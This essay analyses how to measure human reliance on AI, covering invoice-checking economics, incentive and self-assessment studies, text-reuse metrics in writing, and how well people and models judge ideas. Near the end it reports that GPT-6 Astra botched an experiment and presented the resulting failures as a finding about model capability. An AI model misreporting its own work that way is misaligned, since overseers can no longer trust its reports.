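Suppose a bookkeeper uses a model to read invoices, and each uncaught mistake costs her firm $200. If the model makes a mistake on 5% of invoices and a check catches 80% of mistakes, checking one invoice is worth 5% × 80% × $200 = $8. If the check takes $6 worth of her time, she should make it. If a newer model makes mistakes on 2% of invoices, the same check is worth $3.20, which is less than the $6 it takes, so she should skip it.

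The rule explains much of what Vasconcelos and colleagues observed. Higher pay raised the loss from an error, and clearer explanations made checking easier. The rule can also be used to estimate the value of a good uncertainty signal. Suppose the 5% error rate is an average, and the model can flag a fifth of the invoices as doubtful. Of these, 17% contain a mistake, compared with 2% of the rest. Checking a flagged invoice is worth $27.20 and checking any other is worth $3.20, so the bookkeeper can check only the flagged fifth, whereas without the flags she would have to check every invoice.

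The rule leaves out false alarms, in which a check leads the bookkeeper to reject an invoice that the model read correctly. If she rejects 5% of the correctly read invoices and each false alarm costs $100 in late fees and phone calls, the expected loss is 95% × 5% × $100 = $4.75 per invoice. The check is then worth $3.25 instead of $8, which no longer covers its cost. With the newer model, false alarms cost $4.90 per invoice and the check saves only $3.20, so checking would lose money even if it took no time. In both cases, checking raises RSR but lowers RAIR too much to be worthwhile.

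Ibrahim and colleagues point out that errors become harder to detect as systems improve, because the output looks more convincing, so the calculation also shouldn't hold her catch rate at 80% as the error rate falls. If she catches only half of the newer model's mistakes, a check is worth $2. But the rule ignores that checking keeps her in practice and lets her find out the error rate. A firm that stops checking won't notice when a new version of the model does worse, so it should keep checking a random sample even when a check isn't worthwhile under the rule. Finally, the rule assumes that catching a mistake prevents the whole loss, although she may still have to pay to fix it.

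### Paying people to think

The bookkeeper's employer bears the $200 loss, while she bears the effort of checking. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Joshua Holstein and colleagues show how such an arrangement can cause over-reliance even in someone who knows exactly how accurate she and the AI are. She will accept the AI's answer whenever

AI's chance of being right ≥ her own chance − effort / (reward + penalty),

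where effort is what it costs her to solve the problem, reward is what she earns for a right answer, and penalty is what she loses for a wrong one. Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs her nothing and solving the problem takes effort that she values at 1 penny. The last term is then 1/6, or about 17 percentage points. If she is right 75% of the time, she does best for herself by accepting advice from any AI that is right at least 58% of the time. A bonus for right answers that she works out on her own removes this bias if it equals the effort divided by her chance of being right, which is about 1.3 pence here.

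Holstein and colleagues tried such bonuses with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose whether to accept the answer or classify the photograph themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had classified the photograph themselves. The last group earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had classified the photograph themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

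| | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses sharply reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer, but part of the drop was only apparent. Many people chose to solve the problem themselves and then entered the answer the AI had just shown them. A match does not prove copying, because someone who works honestly will often reach the same answer as the AI, but some participants admitted that they copied for the money. Because of this copying, the first row is a poor measure of reliance. On photographs that the AI classified better than people, the targeted bonus cut acceptance from 73% to 52%, yet accuracy rose from 81% to 87%.

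The targeted bonus helped most on the photographs it was meant for, those that people classify better than the AI, where accuracy rose from 50% to 57%. Holstein and colleagues report this gain and the one-point overall gain as statistically significant. But the overall difference is 0.09 standard deviations, and with 60 people in each group, a difference that small would ordinarily be indistinguishable from chance. The targeted bonus also made the task more demanding, and people completed fewer photographs. Multiplying accuracy by the number completed gives about 15.4 right answers per person, compared with 16.3 for people with no bonus, so an employer who wanted the most correct work per hour would have done better paying no bonus. The trial recorded no answers from before the advice, so it cannot show whether RAIR and RSR both improved.

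### Misjudging oneself

People deciding whether to follow advice also have to judge their own ability. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied people who overrate themselves. Its 249 participants answered six logic questions before and after seeing advice from an AI that was right on four of them, then estimated how many they had answered correctly.

| Estimate of own score | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy |
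|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 27% | 27% | 45% |
| Accurate | 58% | 41% | 61% |
| Too low | 65% | 67% | 72% |

People who overestimated their score also switched to the AI's answer less often, in 32% of disagreements compared with about half for the others. He and colleagues conclude that an inflated view of one's own ability leads to under-reliance. This probably explains some of the difference, but the way they formed the groups exaggerates the effect. People who did badly on the six questions were more likely to overestimate their score, so the overestimating group would have contained more low scorers even if confidence had no effect on reliance.

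Some participants then worked through a tutorial of four questions, which gave the right answer and explained why any wrong choice was wrong. Afterwards, they estimated their own scores more accurately. Among those who had overestimated themselves, RAIR rose from 24% to 36% and RSR from 29% to 52%, though neither gain was statistically significant at the study's threshold. Among those who had underestimated themselves, RAIR fell from 68% to 45% and RSR from 72% to 30%. He and colleagues suggest that learning how well they had done made these people feel superior to the AI.

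Regression to the mean could also explain both changes. People who had a lucky first round were likely to land in the group that underestimated itself, and they would probably have done worse in the next round even without a tutorial. Those with an unlucky first round were likely to land in the group that overestimated itself and would probably have improved anyway. The fair comparison is with people who misjudged themselves in the same way but had no tutorial. RSR is especially unstable here because each round contained only two pieces of wrong advice. The trial gives good evidence that a short tutorial improves self-assessment, but much weaker evidence about its effect on reliance.

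Advice can also change how confident people are. In the LSAT task, Bo and colleagues found that people's confidence rose more after a wrong choice about whether to follow the model than after a right one. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) measured confidence before and after advice in a task closer to everyday use, planning events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. In the first study, 200 people could choose whether to see a plan from GPT-4. Those who asked for it tended to have more confidence in the AI and less in themselves. In the second, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people would see the advice, and seeing it raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves.

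The researchers had removed an important step from each of the AI's plans. People who used the advice wrote more detailed plans than those who didn't, probably because the AI's text was long, but they didn't check the advice thoroughly and missed important information. An omission is hard to catch because every sentence on the page may be correct. To notice it, a reader needs some idea of what a complete plan contains, and someone who asked for advice because she lacked confidence may not have one.

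## Measuring reliance on AI in creative work

Colombatto and colleagues knew what was missing from each AI-written plan because they had removed it. A short story has no list of required steps, so nobody can calculate RAIR or RSR for its writer. Researchers who study creative work therefore need other ways to observe reliance and a separate way to judge whether it helped.

### Where the right-or-wrong table breaks down

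In a yes-or-no task, anyone who rejects right advice ends up wrong, but a novelist who rejects a good ending may have an equally good one of her own. If an editor would give both her planned ending and the model's 7 out of 10, she loses nothing by keeping hers. The loss from rejecting a suggestion is the value of the book with it minus the value of the book she writes instead, which can be zero or negative even when the suggestion is excellent.

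A writer may also use a suggestion in part, or react against it. If the model proposes that two estranged sisters make up, she may realise how much she dislikes tidy reconciliations and have one of them emigrate. The finished story contains none of the suggestion, but she might never have found her ending without it.

The table is hard to apply even to writing that has correct answers. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) asked 34 employees of a large company to answer colleagues' questions about matters such as maternity leave and travel. Each person wrote eight replies, and for each one they had a reference document and a reply suggested by an early language model. Four of the eight suggestions were false. The researchers scored every reply on six yes-or-no questions about its accuracy, completeness and faithfulness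 to the document, for a maximum of 48 points per person.

People classed as under-relying, because they ignored correct suggestions, averaged 42.8 points, almost the same as the 43.3 averaged by those who relied appropriately. People who used incorrect suggestions averaged 36.0, and those who made both mistakes averaged 34.3. Ignoring a correct suggestion seems to have made little difference to scores because the answer was also in the document. Many under-reliers copied long passages from it, which kept their replies accurate but made them wordy and sometimes irrelevant.

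This comparison is weaker than it looks. Ashktorab and colleagues place 19 people in the two groups that passed over correct suggestions, but they also report that participants used about 92% of the 136 correct suggestions. That leaves only about 11 unused, too few for each of the 19 to have passed over even one, so the grouping must rest on something other than the stated definition. The statistical test also treats the 272 replies as if each came from a different person. The result is little more than a plausible illustration of how under-reliance can be harmless.

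The study also tested three kinds of cognitive forcing. Some participants had to write their own reply before seeing the AI's, some had to read the document first, and some saw highlighting on the sentences that most resembled the suggestion. Each participant was given one kind, on half of their replies. None clearly reduced the damage from false suggestions.

When the write-first group did not have to write first, they used the AI's text in 61% of replies, compared with 42% for the highlighting group without its highlights. The difference was not statistically significant. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people who found writing first tiring compensated by relying more on the AI when they could. If they are right, a trial that switches cognitive forcing on and off for the same person will make the forcing look more effective than it is, because the forcing also raises reliance in the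 replies used for comparison.

The most useful finding is a list of what people did with false suggestions. Some copied them whole, some made small edits, some cut a part, and some added material from the document. Others kept the false suggestion and added the correct answer. In one case, the AI wrote in its reply to an employee that she could pay for a private hotel stay with the company's credit card. The person writing the final version kept that sentence and then told her to book with her personal card. This person had accepted wrong advice and also given the right answer, so the case fits neither category if responses are recorded only as "accepted" or "rejected".

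### Counting the model's words

Logging when people copy is the simplest way to measure partial use, but it misses some cases. Ashktorab and colleagues gave participants a button to copy the AI's text, then had raters judge whether each reply drew on the suggestion. In 45 of the 142 replies that did, the participant had never pressed the button. One participant first wrote that they did not have the information, then saw the AI's false answer and typed out a version of it.

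Comparing the texts themselves catches more. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, studied 200 people who wrote short stories and 400 who wrote pitches for a digital camera, half of them with an AI assistant. They measured verbatim reuse as

word sequences found in the AI's output but not in the user's prompt / all word sequences in the final text.

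The exclusion matters because a model often repeats what the user has just typed. If a writer's prompt contains the sentence "The lighthouse had been dark for nine years" and the model puts it in a draft, the sentence is still hers.

The share of a story's words that came from the model can understate or overstate how much the writer relied on it for ideas. If 60 words of a 300-word story came from the model and were not in the prompt, reuse is 20%, whether those words describe the weather or the writer took her whole plot from the model and told the rest of it in her own words. Conversely, if she tells the model that the widow steals the boat and keeps the paragraph it writes, the words count as the model's although the event was her idea.

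The length of the sequences changes the figure too. A 300-word story contains 291 sequences of ten words. If the 60 borrowed words form one unbroken passage, 51 of those sequences lie inside it, and reuse is 18%. If they are scattered in six phrases of ten words, only 6 sequences match, and reuse is 2%. With three-word sequences, the same scattered phrases give 16%. Short sequences can still match after light editing, but they also match stock phrases the writer would have used anyway.

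Jo and Raghavan used ten-word sequences for the stories and three-word ones for the much shorter pitches. Changing the sequence length barely changed which participants scored high or low, with correlations of at least 0.94 for the stories and 0.89 for the pitches. So the measure is good for comparing writers within one study, as Jo and Raghavan did when they tested whether a bonus for originality reduces reuse, but comparing percentages from different studies tells us little.

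### Similarity of meaning

To detect borrowed ideas that have been reworded, researchers use software that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. However, two people who write about the same subject will produce similar texts even if neither has seen the other's.

Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, dealt with this by comparing every text with the AI suggestion for its task, whether or not the writer had seen that suggestion. Their 47 participants read "After Twenty Years", an O. Henry story in which a policeman discovers that the old friend he has come to meet is a wanted man. Each participant then did two tasks, one with an AI suggestion and one without. One task was to judge the friend's decision to keep the appointment, and the suggestion was a complete answer. The other was to rewrite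 the final scene from the policeman's point of view, and the suggestion was a five-point outline.

| Similarity to the AI's suggestion | Writer had not seen it | Writer had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| Structure | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| Meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 |
| Positive or negative tone | 0.040 | 0.092 |

Nearly all of the similarity in meaning came from writing about the same story, since people who had never seen the suggestion scored 0.642, compared with 0.676 for those who had. The remaining difference could be due to chance. The other three differences were significant, though the one for shared words only just. Because Welzel and Vincent ran many tests and describe them as exploratory, only the result for tone looks secure.

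Writers appeared to rely more on the complete answer than on the outline when judged by the scores, but a larger share reported using the outline. In the task with the complete answer, shared words, structure and tone all moved towards the AI's text. In the task with the outline, only tone did. Of the 23 people who had the outline, 22 said they had used it, compared with 15 of the 24 who had the complete answer. An outline gives a plan but few sentences, so a writer can follow it and still produce a text that looks nothing like it. The form of help and the type of task changed together, so either could explain the scores. But a researcher using only the scores would have concluded that the outline had almost no influence.

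None of these scores shows that anyone relied too much on AI. Welzel and Vincent call what they measured "adoption" and reserve "over-reliance" for cases where it does harm. They name three such cases: the writer doesn't realise how much the AI has shaped the text, the task was meant to get the writer's own thinking (as in a school essay), or the text misstates what the writer believes.

To help with the first of these, they built a reflective writing interface. Writers paste any AI output they consult into a panel beside their draft, and bars show how closely the draft resembles that output as they type. Four university students tried it while thinking aloud. One found it helpful to see a bar jump after pasting in text, and another tried to lower the bars. A third decided from the bars that they could rely on the AI more.

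A study of four people with no comparison group can't show that the interface improves anyone's writing or judgement. The interface also shares the weakness of the scores it displays, because a student can lower the bars by paraphrasing the model's argument while keeping every idea in it. She would then feel more independent than she was, which is the problem the interface is supposed to solve. Welzel and Vincent warn against treating low similarity as a definition of good writing.

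### Planting bad suggestions

Another approach is to plant clearly bad suggestions, so that there is a right answer again. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used this approach to test whether personalised models make people rely on them more. For five days, 992 people talked to a language model about their relationships. Some had a model that could draw on earlier conversations, others had one with a summary of a survey they had filled in, and a control group had one with no information about them.

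On the last day, participants took a variant of a common creativity test in which they listed unusual uses for a paperclip. They could open a panel of 20 AI suggestions. Ten were plausible, such as hanging holiday ornaments or resetting a router, and ten were supposed to be impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread or extending a wifi signal. The measure of over-reliance was the number of impossible uses in each participant's final list.

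Personalisation made no clear difference to how many impossible uses people accepted. Compared with the control group, people whose model had a memory accepted 0.12 more on average, and people whose model had the survey accepted 0.17 more, both well within the range of chance. The memory group also accepted 0.48 more of the plausible uses. Accepting more good suggestions without clearly accepting more bad ones is what better reliance would look like, though Akbulut and colleagues present the result as a possible sign of susceptibility. The result was also exploratory and was not corrected for the many other comparisons in the study.

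The test has two problems. At least one of the "impossible" uses is possible, because a straightened steel paperclip works as a compass needle once someone has magnetised it. Also, a language model sorted the answers by meaning, so a participant who thought of using a paperclip as a bookmark without opening the panel would still count as having accepted that suggestion. This inflates the counts of accepted suggestions in all three groups, although it can't explain a difference between them. A fourth group with no suggestions would show how many of these ideas people have on their own.

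The pay is a bigger concern. Participants expected 10 cents for each plausible use, up to 20 uses, and another $2 if all 20 were plausible. The panel held only ten plausible uses, so participants had to think of ten more to earn the $2. Someone who couldn't do that lost nothing by copying the impossible suggestions too, because the instructions promised no penalty for copying. Like the participants whom Holstein and colleagues paid per right answer, she might paste in everything because checking earned her nothing extra, even if she could see that some suggestions, such as slicing bread with a paperclip, were impossible.

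Researchers could adapt the method to fiction by planting something that any careful reader would call a mistake, such as a character who appears alive two pages after dying. This would show whether writers check the suggestions they accept, but not whether they give up a strong idea for a bland one, because a bland idea is not a mistake.

### Asking writers how they rely on AI

Questionnaires can cover months of ordinary work that no experimenter observes. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (Hossain and Nawmi, 2026) introduces a scale that distinguishes four types of reliance. Students rate 20 statements from 1 to 7. Hossain and Nawmi tested the scale on 382 undergraduates at a US university. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) reports how many of the same students scored highest on each type.

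| Type | What the student does | Highest score for |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Sets aims before using AI and checks its output | 34.3% |
| Instrumental | Hands over limited jobs, such as rephrasing a sentence | 30.9% |
| Dialogic | Develops ideas with the AI over several rounds | 30.4% |
| Dependent | Accepts its text by default and revises little | 4.5% |

The answers support some of these distinctions. Checking the AI's output and accepting it by default were almost unrelated, so they are not opposite ends of one scale. Strategic reliance turned out to be two habits, checking and planning. Students averaged 5.1 for checking but only 3.5 for planning, and a statistical model that treated the two as one fitted the data badly. Hou and colleagues had found a similar split in 2025 with a scale for group problem-solving. The statements also worked the same way for men and women, for first-generation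 and other students, and for those inside and outside the sciences, so researchers can fairly compare these groups' scores.

Interviews with 14 of the students raise doubts about the percentages. All 14 described several types of reliance, depending on the task, so "a dependent student" is a misleading label. Those who described dependent use spoke of it only as something they used to do. One had let AI do almost all her assignments until she realised that she wasn't learning anything. Students may grow out of dependent use, or they may not like to admit to it, in which case 4.5% is too low. The classification also gives everyone a type, however low their scores, although Hossain describes a further group of about 13% who refuse to use AI on ethical grounds.

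The researchers checked the scores against the same students' responses to other statements, not against their writing. Most of these statements began "I use generative AI tools to" and named a benefit, such as clearer prose, so a student who writes clearly without help has to disagree. As Hossain points out, this design gives the most careful users the lowest scores. It also explains why students with high scores for dependence reported more confidence in writing with AI (a correlation of 0.64), which isn't evidence that they write well. The scale can describe students' habits as they see them, but it can't yet show which habits lead to better or worse work.

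### Comparing with work done without AI

The most direct way to find out what the AI changed is to look at what people write without it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They let 55 of them, chosen at random, use a language model as they liked. About half of those used it little or not at all. Among the heavy users, essays that took neither side were nearly 70% more common.

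However, the heavy users chose to rely heavily on the model. People with no strong opinion about money may be more willing to let a model write for them, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. The study randomized only access, so the safe comparison is between all 55 people with access and the 45 without. Abdulhai and colleagues' method of classifying users is still worth copying. They asked people how much of the text the model had written, then checked their answers against the transcripts.

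In a second study, Abdulhai and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing human and AI revisions of the same drafts. The drafts came from 86 students who wrote essays on self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT, and revised them after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the drafts and comments to three commercial models. The models changed the meaning much more than the students had, and pushed the essays in a common direction, even when instructed to make only minimal edits.

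One student had concluded that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. A model asked to correct only the grammar wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. A count of borrowed words would rank this edit among the lightest forms of help, even though it reversed the student's reason. Because no student had the chance to reject these edits, the comparison shows how much a model will change a text if its author accepts everything, but not how often authors do so.

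### Recording where each idea came from

Writers' recollections are an unreliable measure of who contributed what, especially when both the writer and the AI contributed. In the experiment in *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), people developed ideas with or without AI and later tried to recall the source of each idea and of its elaboration. Compared with cases where the person had done both, the odds of correctly recalling who elaborated an idea were 65% lower when the AI had the idea and the person elaborated it, and 63% lower when the person had the idea and the AI elaborated it. People also overestimated their own accuracy.

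A sound study would record the origin of ideas as the work happens. Jo and Raghavan show that this is practical by saving each participant's text every five seconds, along with the full conversation with the AI. Two people working independently could use such a record to divide a story into its main ideas and note who first produced each one, who changed it and who chose it. A plan the writer makes before she opens the AI gives some evidence of what she would have done alone.

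Suppose a writer plans a story about a postman who retires to the coast. Her final version has 300 words, and 60 of them come from the model.

| Idea | First produced by | Changed by | Chosen by | In her plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hero is a retired postman | Writer | Nobody | Writer | Yes |
| He once kept a letter | Model | Writer, who addressed it to his wife | Writer, from five options | No |
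| He delivers it forty years late | Model | Nobody | Model, in a draft she kept | No |
| His wife tells the story | Writer | Nobody | Writer | No |

The verbatim reuse figure of 20% doesn't reflect that both events in the plot came from the model. Calling it the model's plot would also be unfair, because the writer picked the letter from five options, gave it a reason to matter and came up with the narrator. Logs can't show whether she would have thought of that narrator without the letter.

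A writer's plan is only a rough guide to what she would have written without AI, because writers often abandon their plans. Planning first may also change how people use the AI, as answering a question before seeing its advice does, so some participants should start without a plan. To measure the average effect of using AI, researchers need either a comparison group that writes without it or two comparable pieces from each participant, one written with AI and one without, in random order.

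Judges who don't know which pieces had help can then rate them against the purpose the writers were given. If the judges prefer the unaided pieces, the writers relied on the AI too much on average, even if they kept few of its words. If the judges prefer the aided pieces, even a high level of reuse may have been sensible. Ibrahim and colleagues note that in open-ended work some consequences take days or weeks to appear, so a rating made the same day may miss them. For example, a writer may be pleased with the postman in her story that afternoon but find a month later that she doesn't know how to continue it.

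## Choosing the source of an idea: the person, the model or both

Blind ratings of finished work can show whether writers did better with a model's help than without it, and whether the writers' or the model's ideas were better to begin with. A charity that needs a slogan could ask its staff, ask a model or have the staff work with the model. The best choice depends on which source has better ideas on average, how many ideas the charity can look at and how well it can tell a good one from a bad one.

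### Comparing people, models and pairs

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than whichever of them did better alone. The losses came on tasks where people made a decision, and the results were significantly better where they created something. The AI systems in those experiments are now several generations old, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about current models. The difference between the two kinds of task may last longer because it has a plausible explanation. Someone choosing between two diagnoses has to drop one, while someone writing a slogan can combine the model's rhythm with her own joke.

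Two meta-analyses of generative AI and creativity followed in 2025. De Rooij and Biskjaer found that a single AI system is no more creative than people, according to *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Holzner and colleagues' results suggest that people are more creative with AI than without it, though *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks* (Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues, 2026) notes that the benefit varies a lot between tasks.

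Luan and colleagues also cite the 2024 meta-analysis as evidence that people working with AI are no more creative than people alone, which seems to contradict Holzner and colleagues. But the meta-analysis mainly compared people working with AI to the better of the person alone and the AI alone, as in the test of complementary performance, while Holzner and colleagues compared people who had AI with people who didn't. A copywriter deciding whether to use a chatbot needs the comparison from Holzner and colleagues, but her employer could also use the chatbot without her, so the employer needs the one from the meta-analysis.

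In their own experiment, Luan and colleagues tested whether models produce better ideas when they can revise them. One copy of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, proposed a solution to a problem. A second copy scored the solution for creativity from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the first revised it until the score reached 10, which took about four exchanges. In another version, both copies proposed solutions and gave criticism. The researchers compared these AI pairs with a single copy of GPT-4 that answered once, and with 102 pairs of people who worked together in an online chat in December 2023.

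The three problems were how to improve the food in a staff cafeteria, how to deal with disruptive staff parties and how society could save water. Trained judges rated 1,212 solutions of 50 to 100 words. The table compares the AI solutions with those from pairs of people.

| Problem | Novelty, single AI | Novelty, AI pairs | Usefulness, single AI | Usefulness, AI pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cafeteria food | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher only with separate roles |
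| Staff parties | Higher | Higher | Higher | No clear difference |
| Saving water | No clear difference | Higher | Higher | Higher, especially with separate roles |

Pairs of AIs produced more novel ideas than a single AI did on all three problems. Their ideas were more useful only on the water-saving problem, and only when one copy proposed ideas and the other criticised them. Revising the ideas therefore raised novelty much more reliably than usefulness, perhaps because the critic was scoring creativity.

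The experiment can't show that the AI pairs did better because they had a partner. The pairs had about four attempts at each problem and the single AI had one, so a single model that revised its own idea four times might have done equally well. The comparison could also have been more favourable to people. Luan and colleagues mention that people in groups lose ideas to politeness and turn-taking, yet no participant worked alone. Participants also earned a flat £7 however good their ideas were. No person worked with an AI, so the experiment doesn't show how people and AI working together would have compared.

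### One idea or the best of ten

All these comparisons are between averages. Suppose the staff's slogans average 50 on a scale of true quality, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15, and the model's average 58, with a standard deviation of 8. The model's slogans are usually better, but few are terrible or brilliant. If the charity takes the first slogan it gets, it should ask the model.

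If it collects several slogans and picks the one it likes best, the quality it can expect is

average + *r* × *k* × standard deviation.

Here *r* is the correlation between the charity's judgement and true quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who picks at random. The number *k* is how many standard deviations above average the best idea in the batch is likely to be. It is 0 for one idea, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty.

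| Ideas to choose from | Staff, perfect judge | Model, perfect judge | Staff, *r* = 0.3 | Model, *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 58 | 50 | 58 |
| 5 | 67 | 67 | 55 | 61 |
| 10 | 73 | 70 | 57 | 62 |
| 50 | 84 | 76 | 60 | 63 |

With a perfect judge, the two sources tie at five ideas, and the staff lead 73 to 70 at ten because their best slogans are better than the model's best. But if the judge's ratings correlate only 0.3 with true quality, the model leads again, 62 to 57. A weak judge often misses the brilliant slogans and sometimes picks a terrible one, so she gains less from a wide spread. At ten ideas, the staff lead only if the correlation is above about 0.74. At a correlation of 0.3, the charity would need more than 8,000 slogans from each source before the staff caught up.

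The formula assumes that quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that each idea is an independent draw. The assumption of a normal distribution matters most for large batches, where the result depends on how common exceptional ideas are. The assumption of independence often fails for models, which tend to repeat themselves. If the model's ten slogans are really three slogans in different words, a perfect judge can expect 65 from them instead of 70. Ten slogans from one staff meeting aren't independent either, since people pick up each other's ideas.

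Cost can reverse the result again. If the model can write 1,000 slogans for what ten cost from the staff, a perfect judge can expect 84 from the model and 73 from the staff. If those 1,000 contain only 20 distinct ideas, the model's figure falls to 73, the same as the staff's. Reading 1,000 slogans at two minutes each also takes 33 hours. With a correlation of 0.3, that reading raises the expected quality only from 62 to 66, so a charity with a poor judge has little reason to ask for more than a handful.

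The charity can also pool both sets. A perfect judge choosing from the staff's ten slogans and the model's ten can expect about 76, which is better than from either set alone. But a judge who picks at random can expect 54 from the mixed pool, compared with 58 from the model's slogans alone.

### How well people and models choose

The example takes the judge's skill at choosing ideas as given, but researchers have begun to measure that skill. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied it using AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

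Before the discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the discussion, counting only judgements in which they were highly confident. Some of the early disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which the two scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice in 77% of these.

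The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of the pairs, but the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so even that score could be mostly luck. Nearly all the models scored within the range of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, scored close to chance.

We can put these results into the slogan example. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, a rate of agreement corresponds to a correlation of

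*r* = sin(π × (agreement − 0.5)),

with the angle in radians. Agreement of 60% gives a correlation of 0.31, and 77% gives 0.75. So a charity that chose from ten slogans with the model's level of skill would do better with the model's slogans, 62 to 57. With the researchers' level of skill, the two sources would be level at 67. Even this probably flatters both judges. Baig and colleagues selected pairs with a clear difference in score, which are easier than most, and agreeing with other researchers isn't the same as being right. The 53% agreement before discussion corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.1.

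Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how directly each one answers it. This would be a problem for the charity, because its slogans all answer the same request.

A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objects that the test was unfair to both the researchers and Fable 5. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, and Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and could not search the web. More time might well improve both scores. But people who screen ideas at work are often in a hurry too. A charity with 50 slogans to read, for example, won't spend ten minutes on each.

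Models may also favour their own slogans, since researchers who use language models as judges often find that a model scores its own writing above other text. If so, a model that screens a mixed pool will discard some of the staff's best ideas before anyone reads them. Removing the names may not prevent this, because the model may give higher scores to its own style. The charity could test for this by adding a few human slogans that worked well in past campaigns and checking how the model ranks them.

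### Good on paper, worse in practice

Even an expert's rating of an idea is only a forecast of how it will turn out. In earlier work, reviewers had rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than experts' ideas. In 2025, Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang tested how such ideas turned out in practice. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from an expert or a model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper on the results. When other experts reviewed the papers blind, scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the experts' ideas, which erased the model's earlier lead.

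A judge who overrates one source makes a different error from the random misjudgement in the slogan example. The judge gets that source's average wrong, and collecting more ideas won't correct it. If readers give the model's slogans an average of 58 but the public would give them 48, the charity should not have preferred the model even for a single slogan.

Newer models seem to have a similar weakness. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from six models with the work of human researchers in four fields. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing the source, the AI proposals came closest to human papers from 2026 in presentation and were furthest behind in expected success. The human ideas had an advantage here because they came from finished papers, and the researchers had presumably dropped many ideas that failed. The models often found the topics researchers were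 working on but seldom found the same concrete approaches, and on this measure they reached only 18% of the human level.

The experts gave their lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. This suggests that these ideas were mostly weak rather than missed opportunities, and that the low match with human work was not just a sign of novelty.

In political science, models have a different weakness. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions. Hall and Myers also mention more favourable analyses, which conclude that AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds a human expert's. These results can all be true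 if the tests measure different parts of research, so "who has better research ideas?" is too broad a question to have one answer.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the regular work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, and found that they could suggest promising directions for research but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A manager who had read only the proposal would have had no warning of this. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, on Epoch's tasks and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

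### Ideas that can be checked

Some ideas don't need a good judge because a test can show whether they work. In mathematics, the test can be nearly perfect. The invariant subspace problem concerns operators, which are rules for moving every point of a space. The question was whether every well-behaved operator on a particular infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller flat slice of that space within itself. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a counterexample found by an internal Claude model, an operator that keeps no such slice within itself.

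Anthropic also published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the proof, which passed three checking programs. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem. This check is necessary because a program can confirm that a proof is valid without showing that it answers the intended question. For example, a proof about a more general kind of space would not have settled the problem, since mathematicians already had counterexamples for such spaces.

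A cheap and reliable test changes which source is worth using. Suppose an expert's ideas work one time in ten and a model's only one time in 200. If *p* is the chance that one idea works, the chance that at least one of *n* independent ideas works is

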